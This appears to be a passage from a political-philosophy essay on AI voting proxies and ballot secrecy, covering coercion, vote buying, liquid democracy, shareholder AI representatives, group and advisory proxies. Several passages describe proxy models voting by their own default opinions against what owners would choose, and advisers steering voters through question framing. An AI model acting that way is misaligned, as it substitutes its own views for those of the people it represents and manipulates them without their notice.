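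Families are a difficult case for supporters of openness. Elklit and Maley, whom Mainz and colleagues quote, write that pressure within families often falls into "a grey area between illegal coercion and legitimate persuasion". A husband who refuses to speak to his wife for a week because of her vote has broken no law. Brennan and Pettit believe that social pressure is healthy when it comes from many sides, but make an exception for closed communities whose members all think alike. Most people live in households, which can easily be such communities.

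### Publishing the reasons instead

Vandamme proposes a compromise that keeps votes secret but makes reasons public. In a referendum on a basic income, for example, the ballot paper would list five reasons for each side, such as fairness to unpaid workers or the loss of the incentive to work, plus "another reason". The voter would tick her answer and one or more reasons, and the authority would publish the totals. If the proposal lost mainly because people feared its cost, the government could propose a cheaper version. Vandamme also hopes the list would remind voters to think about other people's interests. He admits that whoever writes the list could manipulate it, and would prefer to have a randomly chosen group of citizens write it.

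Proxies could do this on a scale that would exhaust human voters, because they can give a reason for every vote. The authority would have to publish nothing but the total for each reason, because if it published the ticks on each ballot, a coercer could order Sylvia to tick an unusual combination and then look for it. But the list would no longer remind Sylvia, since she would not see it when her proxy filled it in. The reasons might also come more from the model than from her, as seems to have happened with some of the opinions on Habermolt.

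### What changes when coercion is cheap

Brennan and Pettit expected bribery to fail in a large electorate because a party would have to buy too many votes at too high a price. Their own example suggests the price could be low. If voting for the better candidate is worth a dollar to a man, he gives up only a dollar by selling his vote, apart from any qualms about selling it. A small number of votes can also decide a close result. In the earlier example, the visa bill's supporters needed to change only 1,001. At $20 for each owner and $50 to check each proxy, buying those votes would cost about $70,000. If owners asked for a dollar and software could check a proxy for another dollar, it would cost about $2,000. The buyer would still have to find 1,001 willing sellers without any of them reporting him.

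The absence of records also mattered to Brennan and Pettit. They considered a party that promised to halve the taxes of everyone who could prove they had voted for it, and replied that voters would have no such proof. If a proxy keeps a log of its votes, however, its owner could use the log as proof.

Opponents of the secret ballot put more trust in the law and in a public that finds bribery scandalous. Vandamme suspects that the secret ballot helped create this attitude, which might therefore not survive without secrecy. Even Brennan and Pettit accept secrecy where intimidation persists. They gave Northern Ireland as an example and suggested that an independent tribunal could decide when and where to impose secrecy. If proxies make it easy to threaten people anywhere, such a tribunal would have to impose it almost everywhere.

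Mill's claim that a vote is power over others does not depend on how easy coercion is, and it applies to a proxy's vote as much as to a person's. But the benefit he expected from openness depends on the voter thinking about her audience while she decides, and Sylvia is absent when her proxy decides. If she had to answer for a thousand votes a year, she could read them all beforehand, but that would remove most of the reason for having a proxy. More likely she would tell it to avoid votes that might embarrass her. Brennan and Pettit thought this danger was small for human voters, because most people move in such varied circles that anyone who tailored their votes to please acquaintances would be found out. A proxy that had read all of Sylvia's emails might tailor her votes well enough to avoid this.

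Lever's point about confident people also holds whether coercion is easy or hard. A shy owner could let her proxy write her defence, but her critics would then be arguing with a language model rather than with her.

Another argument for openness is that it would prevent fraud. An article on the political website openDemocracy proposes giving voters authenticated proof of how they voted and publishing the results name by name, so that officials could not invent or alter votes. Zero-knowledge proofs can now provide much of the same assurance without publishing names. Neither method would show that a proxy had understood what its owner wanted.

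### Legislators, delegates and shareholders

Members of parliament vote in public so that the people they represent can hold them to account. An AI proxy represents only its owner, who can hold it to account in private. Publishing its votes would reveal how her vote was cast, just as publishing citizens' ballots would in a parliamentary election.

The comparison with legislators fits better if the proxy uses its own judgement. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had four models vote for a hundred invented Americans. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how good each outcome would be for that person in the short and long term, and voted accordingly.

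On disputed questions, GPT-4o's votes as a delegate agreed with its own default position 63% of the time. When it acted as a trustee and gave most weight to the long term, this rose to 83%. Average support across the models for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On questions where experts largely agree, trustees' votes were closer to expert opinion, and support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The models are now old, but newer ones also have default opinions.

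A trustee proxy therefore has some power that its owner never gave it, and other citizens have good reason to want that power checked. They can check it without seeing anyone's votes, because the slant comes from a model that many proxies share, and Fulay and colleagues measured it using only invented people.

Liquid democracy falls between electing a parliament and having citizens vote on everything. Each voter can vote herself or lend her vote to a delegate, and take it back at any time. A delegate who holds 500 votes is much like a small legislator. House of Stake's *Delegates and participants*, which sets the rules for the NEAR blockchain's governing body, expects officially endorsed delegates to publish their reasons and take part in at least 80% of votes.

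Germany's Pirate Party, which adopted liquid-democracy software around 2010, long disputed whether members should vote under their real names. Supporters said that members could check an online result only if they could see who cast each vote. The party campaigned for data protection, and opponents did not want a permanent, searchable record of every member's opinions. Both sides had a point, partly because the software treated a delegate with hundreds of votes much like a member with one. It would make more sense to publish the votes of anyone who votes on behalf of, say, a hundred people or more, and to keep the rest secret. Sylvia's proxy would then vote in secret, unless enough people copied its profile to make it a delegate.

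Shareholders have a similar arrangement. A mutual fund holds shares for many investors and votes those shares at company meetings. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, each investor has an AI representative that estimates the probability, *π*, that she would support a proposal. The fund weights this by her share of its money, *v*, and adds up the results:

support = Σ *vᵢπᵢ*.

Suppose one investor owns 60% of a fund and has a 0.9 probability of supporting a proposal, while another owns 40% and has a 0.2 probability of supporting it. Weighted by ownership, support is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. The fund can cast 62% of its votes in favour, or all of them. Each investor receives her representative's decision and the reasons for it, and can correct the decision. The public needs to see only how the fund voted, which American funds already have to publish. The fund is therefore accountable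 for its votes, as a legislator is, while its investors' preferences can stay private.

The fund would still know what every investor thinks. This matters less than it would in politics, because investors may sell their votes along with their shares. But an employee who owned shares in her company might not want her employer to learn that her representative had opposed the board. Investors may also have little interest in instructing a representative. Only 2% of eligible investors joined a Vanguard pilot that let them choose among ready-made voting policies, according to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*.

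### Proxies for groups

If publishing a proxy's votes is a problem because the proxy has only one owner, one remedy is for many people to share it. Gudiño-Rosero's twins of Swiss parties combined the records of many lawmakers. In October 2025 the NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, planned something similar for ordinary members. NEAR Foundation's *[Draft] AI Governance Product Roadmap* describes software that sorts members' opinions into clusters and creates a persona for each cluster, called an "archetype", to which members can delegate their votes. Members could later turn an archetype into a personal digital twin with a private memory.

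The final version, NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, is simpler. In its middle stage, one AI delegate would vote according to published criteria, and users could copy and adapt the delegate. A member who commented on the plan wanted to limit how many votes the delegate could hold. Jack Laing, who wrote the roadmap, had told another member that AI delegates would take years to gain a majority of the voting power, if they ever did.

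A group proxy can do everything in public. Anyone could read its profile, rehearse its votes and complain when it departed from its principles, without giving any member a receipt. Only the choice of group would need to be secret, since a coercer who knew Sylvia's group would know all her votes. She could make that choice in a polling booth once a year, as people now choose a party, and the authority would only have to count each group's members.

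She would lose her individual voice. A choice among 20 groups can convey at most 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) about what a voter wants, while a thousand yes/no votes could convey up to a thousand bits. The practical loss may be smaller, because personal proxies are imperfect too. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, the richest personal data let Claude Opus 5.5 match only 124 more answers in a thousand than demographics alone did. Groups based on opinions should do better than groups based on age and income.

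Hidalgo would probably object, because he wanted digital twins to free citizens from having to accept a party's whole bundle of policies. People whose opinions don't fit a single cluster would object more strongly, especially if they had no say in how the software drew the clusters. A group proxy's accuracy would also be harder to check. As Gudiño-Rosero points out, researchers can compare a personal twin with the person, but a collective twin has to preserve the disagreements among its members. If the members of Sylvia's group split evenly on the visa bill, either vote would misrepresent half of them.

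### Proxies that only advise

A proxy could also advise its owner without having a credential to vote for her. It would read the bills and tell her how she would probably want to vote and why, and she would then vote in a booth. Her employer could read all its advice and still not know whether she had followed it, so a buyer would have no reason to pay more for her vote than before proxies. She could inspect the proxy fully without creating a receipt for her vote, and auditors could test the shared model on invented profiles.

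The NEAR Foundation started with an advisory tool, announced in *AI Governance Dashboard (Alpha)*, that summarises proposals, screens them against a set of criteria and answers questions. One tester found that the tool's general chatbot would discuss Ukrainian history but gave only generic directions for making a proposal.

A more competent adviser could steer people without their noticing. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards the ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. If an adviser wrongly advised 2% of owners to vote yes, and four-fifths of them followed the advice, the yes vote would rise by 1.6 percentage points. That is enough to decide a close vote, and a secret ballot would not prevent it.

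The greatest drawback is scale. At 30 seconds a ballot, a thousand votes a year would take more than eight hours in the booth, not counting time to read the advice. Forty votes would take 20 minutes, which many people could manage. Grandi would object that this still leaves out everyone who has no time to vote, the people his avatars were meant to represent. Lever would object less, since nobody would have to defend a vote in public.

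### Secrecy for some questions only

Citizens of two Swiss cantons, Glarus and Appenzell Innerrhoden, vote on cantonal matters by a show of hands at a yearly open-air assembly and on federal matters by secret ballot. A country with AI proxies could similarly have them vote openly on matters such as park benches and opening hours, where few people would bother to threaten anyone over a vote, and secretly on matters such as refugees or the instructions for a superintelligent AI. Anyone could then audit most of a proxy's votes.

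But the open votes would reveal something about the secret ones. Even if each open vote matched Sylvia's leaning on refugees only 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent votes would identify it about 98% of the time. Real votes would reveal less, because many would have nothing to do with refugees. A human voter can always depart from her pattern in the booth, but a proxy that uses the same profile for both kinds of vote will usually follow it. Sylvia would be safer if she let her proxy handle the open questions and voted on the secret ones herself.

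Somebody would also have to decide which questions called for a secret vote. A government that wanted to know who opposed it could classify a sensitive question as routine, so that votes on it were public. One safeguard would be to make a vote secret whenever a small share of citizens asked for it, without publishing the names of those who asked. Small towns might need this often, because neighbors can fall out bitterly over something as minor as a park bench outside someone's house.

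Brennan and Pettit would also dislike the division, because it would hide votes on the questions where voters have the most power over other people, and where Mill thought they should have to answer for it. In *Open-Secret Voting*, Vermeule (2015) suggests that a group can use both methods, voting once openly and once in secret, and treat one result as a second opinion on the other. Proxies would make the extra vote easy to hold. They could cast open, non-binding votes on the visa bill for owners who agreed to this, and the same owners could then cast binding votes in a booth. If 70% of the proxy votes but only 48% of the booth votes were in favour, either the proxies had misunderstood many of their owners or many owners had been afraid to let them vote honestly.
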